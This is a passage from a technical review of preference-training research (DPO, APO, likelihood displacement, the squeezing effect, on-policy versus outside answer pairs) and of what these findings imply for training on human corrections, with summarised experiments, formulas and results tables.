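The chosen answer becomes less likely when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Unlikely tokens generally produce larger gradients than likely ones, so a correction that the model would rarely write is less likely to be affected at the start of training. The risk can grow as the correction becomes more likely and the original less so. When Jian and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose slowly at first and then fell, while that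 of the rejected answer fell throughout. The expression above changed from positive to negative during the run.

### When the answers are too similar

Even a one-word answer can lose probability, because training cannot adjust each token's logit independently. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained three models to prefer one single-token reply over another. They first made the preferred reply likely with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

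A model computes a token's logit as the inner product of the *hidden embedding*, a vector representing the text so far, and the token's own vector, its *unembedding*. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, so whatever the two words share cancels out. In an invented example with two coordinates, negation and plainness, "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The difference is (−1, 1), which means less negative and plainer. Moving in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". Similarly, training on an editor's change from "There are definitely no people in the room" to "No people are visible" could, in principle, push a model towards inventing people.

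For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2 .$$

This score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' condition, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, taking sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and training a separate model on each set. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. Edit distance did not predict displacement, since the chosen answers became more likely in almost all of the sets ranked by it.

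That result counts against the suggestion in *Smaug*, though less heavily for corrections than for ordinary data. The public datasets consist of separate answers to the same prompt, so even their closest pairs may not resemble a text with one word replaced. The score also depends on whether the editor deletes or adds text. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on one of the datasets). If an editor only deletes a sentence, $H_l$ equals $H_w$ plus further terms, and the score is positive. If the editor only adds a sentence, the score is negative. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. On this account, corrections that only remove invented details would be the most prone to displacement, although their experiments contain no such edits.

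They then showed that displacement can damage a model. They took two models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each generate two answers to every request in a safety benchmark. A judge model marked which answers were refusals. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, yet the share of requests they refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was making one refusal less likely to favour a similar one, and compliant answers became more likely.

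This is literal harm, and it came from training on the models' own samples. When Razin and colleagues instead used answers written by a range of other models and labelled by human raters, the chosen answers gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop. Off-policy answers were safer here, presumably because the two answers in each pair differed more. Training on only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores also prevented the damage, and raised refusals more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. For corrections, the experiment suggests that a fresh edit can fail because it is too close to the original, which is the opposite of the problem in the support argument.

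Training on one pair can also make the chosen answer in another less likely. When Kim and colleagues extended their one-step experiment from a single pair to a whole dataset, many chosen answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers to different prompts. Corrections of image descriptions could easily interfere in this way, since "two people" can be wrong for one photograph and correct for another.

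### Pushing down what the model would not have written

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, examines where probability goes when training makes a token less likely. The update reverses the direction given earlier, so it lowers the rejected token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most. Ren calls this the *squeezing effect*.

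In this invented example with four possible next words, the resulting probabilities depend heavily on which word training pushes down. Each of the last two columns gives the probabilities after one large training step.

| Next word | Before training | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

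Pushing down D, which the model hardly ever produced, frees less than one percentage point of probability. Yet A gains nine points, nearly all of them from B and C, which were not part of the update. Pushing down A, the most likely option, instead raises all three alternatives.

In a DPO pair, the squeeze is absent at the first word where the answers differ, because the terms in $p$ cancel there. Ren points out that the terms cancel less completely as the two texts diverge, so the squeeze builds up over the rest of the answer. A small simulation with random sequences and a 16-token vocabulary supports this. Training on pairs made the model's distributions more peaked, while training only on chosen sequences flattened them.

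Ren also found signs of squeezing in language models. After ten epochs of SFT, DPO reduced the probability of almost every text that Ren tracked, including texts unrelated to the training data. But probability kept rising for one sequence, constructed from the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. Such a sequence need not be a sensible sentence. Ren links this concentration of probability to the endless repetition of a phrase, a familiar fault of models after DPO.

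The squeezing effect is a reason to worry more about stale edits than fresh ones. The first updates on a fresh edit lower the probability of tokens that the model favours and spread it over the alternatives. On a stale edit, such as one of the old translation corrections of Dhaipule and colleagues, they lower the probability of some errors that the current model already avoids. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the loss doesn't weaken these early updates. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already identifies as wrong, and argues that the falling weight often fails to suppress their gradients.

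Jian and colleagues tested what happens to a model's most likely reply when the training pairs leave it out. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 replies. For training, they used five correct replies as chosen answers and five incorrect ones as rejected answers. DPO made the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted reply. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, training on pairs built from another system's errors may therefore make that answer even more likely.

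Ren tried a remedy that also tests the explanation. Before DPO, Ren ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down unlikely text. At first, the resulting model was slightly worse than one given the usual SFT on chosen answers alone, with ChatGPT, as judge, preferring its answers 47% of the time. After both models had four epochs of identical DPO training, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The squeezing effect predicts this gain, although the additional SFT data might have helped in other ways. For corrections, the method has an obvious drawback, because the model must first train on the errors that the editors removed.

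Fresh edits still have this problem to some extent, because the rejected answer becomes less likely as training proceeds, and later updates push down text that the model has by then stopped writing. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of DPO that makes chosen answers more likely from the part that makes rejected ones less likely, and suggests that the second part may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. Removing rejected answers altogether could therefore make the model generalise less well.

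### Learning who wrote the answer

A model can also reduce the loss by learning a feature that all the chosen answers share but that is irrelevant to their quality. If every chosen answer comes from the same author and every rejected one from the model, the model can widen the margin on every pair by shifting towards the author's style. The gradient weights on the pairs then fall towards zero before the model has learned much else.

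Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found results that fit this description in safety training. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, a round of SFT, then trained copies of each with DPO on different sets of pairs. All the sets used the same 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. They then sent the models harmful requests from a standard test set and had GPT-4o rate 100 of the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The *attack success rate* is the share of responses rated 5. The averages below are calculated from the individual models' results.

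| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success rate | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of the model's own answers | worst of its own answers | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| best from a pool of 11 models | worst from the pool | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| human choice in the original dataset | the alternative in the dataset | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| best from a pool of 6 similar-sized models | worst from the pool | 28.3% | 3–45% |
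| GPT-4o's answer | the model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| a larger model's answer | the model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| human choice in the original dataset | the model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. In every family, the models trained on pairs of their own answers were the safest, and those trained on chosen answers from outside sources and their own rejected answers did worst. Applying the same methods to general prompts made almost no difference on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

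Wang and colleagues looked for a shortcut in two ways. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but declined slowly on self-generated pairs. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own hardly overlapped, while its scores for the chosen and rejected answers in self-generated pairs overlapped considerably. Across all models and datasets, safety was best when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. They suggest that training on very easy pairs encourages the model to learn style, and that very hard pairs contain too little information about safety.

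The experiments did not identify which feature the models had learned. In one of the mixed datasets, matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers only lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks gave a rate of 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Easy separation is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier should easily distinguish a polite refusal from instructions for a crime.

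The experiment also has a weakness in its labels. In the three worst datasets, the source of an answer determined its label, and nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one. A model's refusal could therefore be labelled as the rejected answer. In the original dataset, neither answer came from the model being trained, but people had compared the answers, and it led to less than half the attack success rate of the unchecked mixtures. Part of the damage may therefore come from wrong labels. The results also depend on the measure. On an older, keyword-based measure that Wang and colleagues also used, the pool of 11 models did as well as or better than self-generated pairs for all six models. Their results don't include the models before DPO, so they show which data worked better but not whether any of it made a model less safe than before.

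Wrong labels and shortcuts should be less of a problem with human corrections, since the order within each pair is reliable and much of the original wording survives. In the experiment, "human-chosen" meant that people chose between texts written by models, so the results don't show whether a model would learn a human editor's style in the same way. The risk presumably grows as editors rewrite more of the text and as more corrections come from a few people with strong habits.

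### When revisions beat the model's own samples

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, found the result most favourable to corrections. Their method, *contrastive learning from AI revisions* (CLAIR), uses a model instead of a human to make new edits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revised each answer, with instructions to make minimal improvements and copy the parts that needed no correction.

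They built three other datasets on the same prompts for comparison. In the first, GPT-4-turbo judged pairs of Llama's own answers. In the second, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer without seeing Llama's, and that answer automatically became the chosen one. The third contained judged answers from other models, and about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama. The two answers in each revised pair were the most similar by two measures of overlap, but the revisions were still extensive. Turning an original into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, compared with 1,258 for turning one of Llama's own answers into another.

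D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed losses that control each answer separately, which they call *anchored preference optimization* (APO). Let $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, so that the DPO margin is $r_w - r_l$. The two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely and when the rejected one becomes less likely, and a large drop in the rejected answer's likelihood can't fully make up for a drop in the chosen answer's. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO assigned the same loss whether the chosen answer rose by 10 and the rejected one fell by 10, or both fell, by 10 and 30 respectively. The APO-zero loss is −0.46 in the first case and −0.22 in the second, so it favours raising the chosen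 answer. The APO-down loss is −0.15 in the first and −0.61 in the second, so it favours lowering both answers, which makes sense when the model can already write something better than the chosen answer.

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, in two versions from June and August 2024. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table lists the gain in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, with the June result first.

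| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own answer and its revision | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
| two own answers, judged | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| own answer and an unrelated GPT-4-turbo answer | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| other models' answers, judged | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |

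With plain DPO, training on revisions gave much worse results than training on the model's own judged answers on the June version of the benchmark, and negligibly worse results on the August version. With APO-zero, revisions gave better results, again with a much larger difference on the June version. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the benchmark itself to pick the best checkpoint, so the highest scores are somewhat inflated, but the averages over all 18 checkpoints show the same pattern. On the June version, training on revisions averaged 1.68 points below the starting model with DPO and 2.93 points above it with APO-zero. On another benchmark, in which a language model compares answers without reference solutions, the judged answers gave better results.

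Changing the loss made such a difference because DPO on the revisions had led to displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, but later it resembled APO-down and made the chosen answers less likely too. APO-zero kept their likelihood higher, and the model did better.

Their measurements are also relevant to the support argument. Before training, Llama gave the revisions low probabilities and its own answers high ones. After training, it was still more likely to write the originals than the revisions. It nevertheless gained up to 7.65 points, so it learned something useful from the revisions.

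The unrelated GPT-4-turbo answers help reconcile these findings with those of Wang and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the revisions, and the probabilities of both sets of answers followed much the same course during training, yet DPO on the unrelated answers made the model worse. Wang and colleagues' pairs have the same structure, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the model itself, and they also performed badly, though only on safety. SFT on the unrelated answers improved Llama by up to 5.05 points, so the text itself was not the problem. The harm came from applying a contrastive loss to two separately written answers, which trains the model on every difference between them as if each were a reason for the preference. A revision keeps the outline of the original, so more of the remaining differences are improvements.

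It is still unclear whether human corrections would do as well, because GPT-4-turbo made all the revisions and could improve clarity and engagement as well as accuracy. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mention that Meta used human revisions to develop its Llama 3.1 models, apparently to increase the difference in quality and not to keep the edits small. Their results suggest using APO-zero for a fresh correction that is better than anything the model would write, and APO-down for a stale one that the model has already surpassed. APO-down did best on the judged answers, which came from mostly weaker models.

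## Do a model's own samples make better pairs than answers from outside?

Several groups have compared training a model on pairs of its own answers with training the same model, by the same method, on pairs of answers from elsewhere. Models that have already had thorough instruction training usually do better with their own samples, while weaker models often learn more from other systems' answers. None of these experiments used human edits, but one included pairs that resembled corrections, with the chosen answer coming from outside and the rejected answer from the model itself.

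### Four ways to combine the sources

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the source of the chosen answer and the source of the rejected answer separately. They also offer a mathematical reason to expect trouble from outside answers. It treats the DPO loss on one pair as a function of two probabilities, $\pi_w$ for the chosen answer and $\pi_l$ for the rejected one. The derivatives of the loss then have the ratio

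$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

As the rejected answer becomes less probable, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to its probability grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen answer's probability shrinks to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting the chosen answer and only suppresses the rejected one. They expect this to cause likelihood displacement, because the two answers share many words.

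The imbalance comes largely from taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. When a probability is tiny, any ordinary change in it is minute, so the derivative of the loss is huge. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the chosen answer and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one, which are equal in size throughout training. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with training a separate reward model, where the derivatives for the two rewards are equal and opposite, but DPO's derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are also equal and opposite. They report in their appendix that the gradients for single tokens are of similar size for both answers.

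The remaining part of the argument is that a pair can also saturate through its rejected answer. Lowering the rejected answer's probability widens the margin just as raising the chosen answer's does, so if the model can easily make the rejected answer less likely, the pair stops contributing before the chosen answer has gained much. Yan and colleagues therefore expect a model's own samples to work better as rejected answers, since they start out likely and take longer to become negligible. By this reasoning, an edit of the current model's output has an advantage over an edit of an older model's output.

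They illustrated the argument with a small network that chooses among ten answers to each of four prompts. Four of the answers served as chosen answers, four as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the training pairs. An "on-policy" answer started with a probability of 0.12 and an "off-policy" answer with 0.02. When both the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy, the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability went to the two unseen answers. Later in training, the probabilities of the chosen answers fell, as the theory predicts.

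The starting conditions explain part of the difference between the four cases. Because the ten probabilities add up to one, the two unseen answers start at 0.02 each when both sides are on-policy, 0.22 each when only one side is, and 0.42 each when neither is. Ren's squeezing effect favours likely answers, so the unseen ones were bound to gain more in the off-policy cases. In real models, too, an unlikely pair leaves most of the probability on texts outside the pair. But the small network exaggerates the effect, since it also trains on the same few pairs for hundreds of rounds.

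The experiment with real models used mathematics problems and two versions of Baichuan2, with 13 and 33 billion parameters. The larger model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and GPT-4, given the reference solution, picked the best and the worst. This produced 5,826 pairs. The outside chosen answers were the reference solutions, and the outside rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. Yan and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 problems from MATH, the source of the training problems, and 1,072 from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of solutions that received full marks from GPT-4, which required both a correct answer and correct working.

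| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan's | Baichuan's | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| reference solution | Baichuan's | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan's | Qwen's | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| reference solution | Qwen's | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

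Pairs that match a reference solution with Baichuan's own attempt have the same form as corrected pairs. Yan and colleagues note that this recipe is common in industry and call it detrimental. It did worse than pairs of Baichuan's own samples for both model sizes on both benchmarks, but it lowered the model's original score in only two of those four cases. The larger model gained 3.5 points on MATH, nearly as much as from its own samples, and lost 7.3 points on SuperCLUE. The smaller one lost 1.2 points on MATH and gained 1.6 on SuperCLUE. If the problems count as independent trials, the 7.3-point loss is about four standard errors and the 1.2-point loss is less than two. The larger model's loss on SuperCLUE, whose problems are unlike those in the training set, is therefore the only clear case in this experiment of training making the model worse.

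Yan and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token, which shows how far the reference solutions were from what the model would write. Before training, the larger model gave them an average of −1.43 and its own rejected attempts −0.35. If both texts had 100 tokens, the rejected attempt's total log-probability would be 108 higher, compared with 40 in the earlier invented example. After DPO the averages were −1.27 and −0.43. Over 100 tokens, that closes 23 units of the gap and leaves 85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 2.3, and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09 while most of the gap remains, as the support argument predicts.

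The same measurements fit the theory of Yan and colleagues less well. DPO made the reference solutions more likely, so a fall in their probability did not cause the harm on SuperCLUE. The chosen answers became less likely only with Baichuan's own pairs, which gave the best results. Yan and colleagues point out that the probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly with those pairs, but the speed of that fall doesn't explain how the other three kinds of pairs ranked. In the smaller model, it fell fastest when the reference solutions were chosen and Baichuan's answers were rejected, yet these pairs did better on both tests than the two kinds with Qwen's answers.

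The experiment is weaker evidence about corrections than the form of the pairs suggests, because the reference solutions were written without seeing the model's attempts. The two solutions in a pair therefore differ in method, layout and wording as well as in correctness. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a large difference between revisions and unrelated answers by the same strong model, and reference solutions resemble the unrelated answers. Yan and colleagues also did not run SFT on the reference solutions, which would have shown whether the problem was the text itself or its contrast with the model's attempts. They do not describe checking that Qwen's solutions were wrong, so some pairs may have trained the model to avoid a correct solution.

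The 13B model's "own" samples actually came from the larger model, because the 13B model could not write enough good solutions. Yan and colleagues justify this by the two models' shared training data. The 13B model did assign these samples a higher average log-probability per token than the reference solutions (−0.92 against −1.68), but the larger model assigned the same kind of text −0.36. The most successful pairs for the 13B model therefore used answers from a stronger, related model, which were close to its own style and better than it could usually write.

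### Fixed data and fresh samples

Other work compares training on a fixed set of pairs with sampling new pairs as the model changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran both with the same loss, IPO. Most of their models had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and their four tasks included summarisation and helpful dialogue. They used a model with 11 billion parameters instead of human judges, both to label the fixed pairs and to measure how often each trained policy's answers beat those of a strong baseline.

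Both methods started from the same fixed preference pairs. The offline runs trained on them directly, while the online runs used them to train a separate preference model, which then labelled fresh answers from the policy throughout training. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, and the online ones generally won more often. The online policies also had higher peak performance on every task.

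The offline policies were better at telling good answers from bad, but the online policies wrote better answers. Tang and colleagues used each policy as a classifier by checking which of two answers had gained more probability since the start of training. The offline policies ordered 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies ordered less than 50% correctly. Higher accuracy didn't predict better writing among the offline runs either.

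Likelihood displacement helps explain why a policy that ranks answers well may not generate good ones. The policy can rank two texts correctly even as both lose probability to worse texts. In these experiments, the better answers in the fixed data became less likely under every method, and the drop was steepest offline. Unlike training on a fixed data set, online training can correct this. If a new kind of bad answer becomes more likely, the policy soon produces it, and the preference model can give it a low score.

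Tang and colleagues then tested whether the online runs succeeded because they used a wider range of texts. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. On most tasks, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed data, even though it had seen the same answers and labels as the successful online policy. Light shuffling did no damage, but heavier shuffling did. A model apparently learns most from a pair at the point in training when it would produce such answers itself. A correction would therefore become less useful as the model changes, even if its content were faultless.

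When SFT on the better answer of each pair replaced the contrastive loss, shuffled data did about as well as online training. Shuffled data also came closer to the online results on two of three tasks when the policy was larger, at up to 11 billion parameters. How much the order matters therefore depends on the loss, and perhaps on the size of the model.

Tang and colleagues found that better answers alone did not close the gap. They trained the starting policy offline on pairs of very good answers, taken from a policy at the end of online training, and it improved only slightly. Pairs with one answer from the starting policy and one from an early stage of online training worked much better than pairs of an early and a late answer. Both sets contained clear differences in quality, so Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one answer in each pair should come from the starting policy. A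 fresh edit meets this condition because the original answer came from that policy, but a stale edit may not.

These results don't show that answers from outside make bad pairs. Before preference training, Tang and colleagues ran SFT on all the answers in the fixed data, both chosen and rejected, which brought the policy close to those answers. Their comparison of online and offline training is therefore mostly a comparison of fresh and outdated samples. The online runs also benefited from a preference model that could judge new answers and classified pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size.

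Around the same time, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar's group also found no clear gain from online sampling in some conditions, such as when the fixed data already included the answers that the reward model rated highest. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, object that the study's controlled setting differs from how developers train language models in practice. Later experiments with larger models and stronger outside sources have produced more mixed results.

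### Where outside answers do better

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, trained a version of Mistral-7B that had been through SFT but little else. They built one set of preference pairs from the model's own answers and another from those of a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each model answered prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt. DPO on Qwen's answers gave clearly better results than DPO on Mistral's own.

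The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a strong baseline. The score is usually a win rate adjusted for length, because such judges favour long answers. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had full instruction training. For these models, their own samples did better than answers from outside.

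*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same division between models. Its outside pairs were the answers that come with UltraFeedback, which were generated by models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. A single preference model labelled both these pairs and the models' own samples, so both were judged by the same standard. Li and Khashabi also compared models' own samples with UltraFeedback's answers, but used a different reward model for the labels. All three groups used AlpacaEval 2.0, so their results fit in one table, which gives length-adjusted win rates in per cent after one round of DPO.

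| Model | Outside answers | Before | After outside pairs | After own pairs | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 47.9 | 57.2 | 68.4 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | Sun and colleagues |
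| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | Li and Khashabi |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | Li and Khashabi |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | UltraFeedback | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | Sun and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | UltraFeedback | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Sun and colleagues |

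Training on outside pairs improved nine of the ten models or settings, often by a wide margin, so it doesn't generally make a model worse. Training on a model's own samples lowered the scores of the three weakest models. A weak model's two answers to a prompt may both be poor, and training on the pair then teaches it to imitate the less poor one.

The two results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much the choice of outside answers matters. Training on UltraFeedback's answers raised its win rate by about 3 points, and training on Qwen's raised it by about 24. The two experiments also differed in their labelling and settings, and training on the model's own samples raised the win rate far more in the second experiment too. In that experiment, the model's own samples beat Qwen's answers by only 1.2 points. Gemma's own samples beat Qwen's answers by 2.6 points, but they beat answers from Athene-70B,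 another large model, by 11.2.

The evidence for weaker models is more limited than the number of rows suggests. Wang, Li and colleagues' Mistral model and Sun and colleagues' Zephyr model are both SFT versions of Mistral-7B from the same project, so their matching results are not fully independent. For Phi-2 and Pythia, the differences are small and all the scores are low. Tulu, also an SFT-only model, did slightly better with its own samples.

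#### The stage of training

Sun and colleagues propose that a model goes through two stages. In the first, which they call *preference injection*, it has learned little about what judges prefer and benefits from varied answers. In the second, *preference fine-tuning*, it can already produce good answers and benefits from high-quality ones. They tested this by giving each model a second round of DPO and changing the source of the pairs between rounds.

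Zephyr's results fitted the idea best. In the first round, outside pairs added 12.7 points and pairs of its own samples added 5.6. After a first round on outside pairs, a second round added 3.0 points with outside pairs and 12.5 with its own samples. Zephyr therefore did best with outside pairs first and its own samples second, reaching 33.3%, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own samples. Llama did better with its own samples in both rounds, whichever pairs the first round had used, while Phi-2 did better with outside pairs in both.

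Sun and colleagues predicted which source would help by having the preference model compare each of the policy's two answers with each of the two outside answers for every prompt. If the policy's answers win more than half of these comparisons, the trainer should use them. At the start, Llama's answers won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which correctly predicted the better source for all three models. After a round of training on outside pairs, Zephyr's answers won 66%, and its own samples had become the better choice.

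The test failed once, on Zephyr after a first round of training on its own samples. Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons, which predicted that its own samples would help more, but outside pairs improved it by 8.5 points and its own by 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% once they adjusted for length. The adjusted figure would have predicted the right source. The test may therefore be little more than a comparison of quality, in which a trainer uses whichever answers are better, though they present it as a measure of the training stage.

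Training on their own samples could hurt the stronger models too. In one run with a different contrastive loss, SLiC-HF, Llama's win rate rose to 28.9% after training on outside pairs, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own samples. With DPO, the same sequence raised it to 40.6%.

#### The kind of task

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. Li and Khashabi compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each type of AlpacaEval instruction. Overall, the two versions scored almost the same, at 27.3% and 27.9%. But the version trained on its own samples scored 5.72 points higher on mathematics and 7.02 points higher on coding, while scoring 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 points lower on personal recommendations. These figures compare the two trained models with each other, so they don't mean that training on its own samples made the model worse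 at creative writing than it was before.

Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own samples suit tasks with a correct answer, while outside answers help where people want different things and many answers are acceptable. Answer length didn't explain the pattern. The advantage of own samples in mathematics agrees with the results of Yan and colleagues, who had a reference solution for every problem. But AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, split among the task types, and its judge compares two answers without checking them against a solution. The differences of about three points in open-ended tasks are the least certain.

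If the pattern holds, it is discouraging for many uses of human corrections. People often correct details that are either right or wrong, such as an object count in an image description or the translation of a term, and the model's own samples seem to have the greatest advantage on such tasks. That advantage depends on the model sometimes getting the answer right. Yan and colleagues had to discard the problems on which all eight attempts were equally bad, and a correction has no substitute on those problems.

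### Quality against closeness

Most of these results can be explained by how good the answers are and how close they are to what the model would write. The model has more to learn from better answers, but it learns more easily from answers like its own. It is usually hard to get both, because a model's own answers are limited by its ability, and much better answers tend to come from other sources.

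Wang, Li and colleagues measured both properties. For quality they used a reward model's score. For closeness they used a *consistency weight*, taken from earlier work:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position. If three possible next words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.54. The most likely word then contributes a ratio of 1.3 and the least likely a ratio of 0.19. A text made of words as likely as the model's usual choices scores about 1, whatever its length, which avoids the problem of a fixed probability threshold.

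They then built four sets of pairs for Gemma. The first used Gemma's own answers, and the second used Qwen's. For the third, Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers in its own style. For the fourth, Qwen wrote only the first few tokens of each answer and Gemma wrote the rest. Arena-Hard, the second test in the table, consists of 500 difficult prompts.

| Source of both answers | Reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
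|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| opening by Qwen, rest by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

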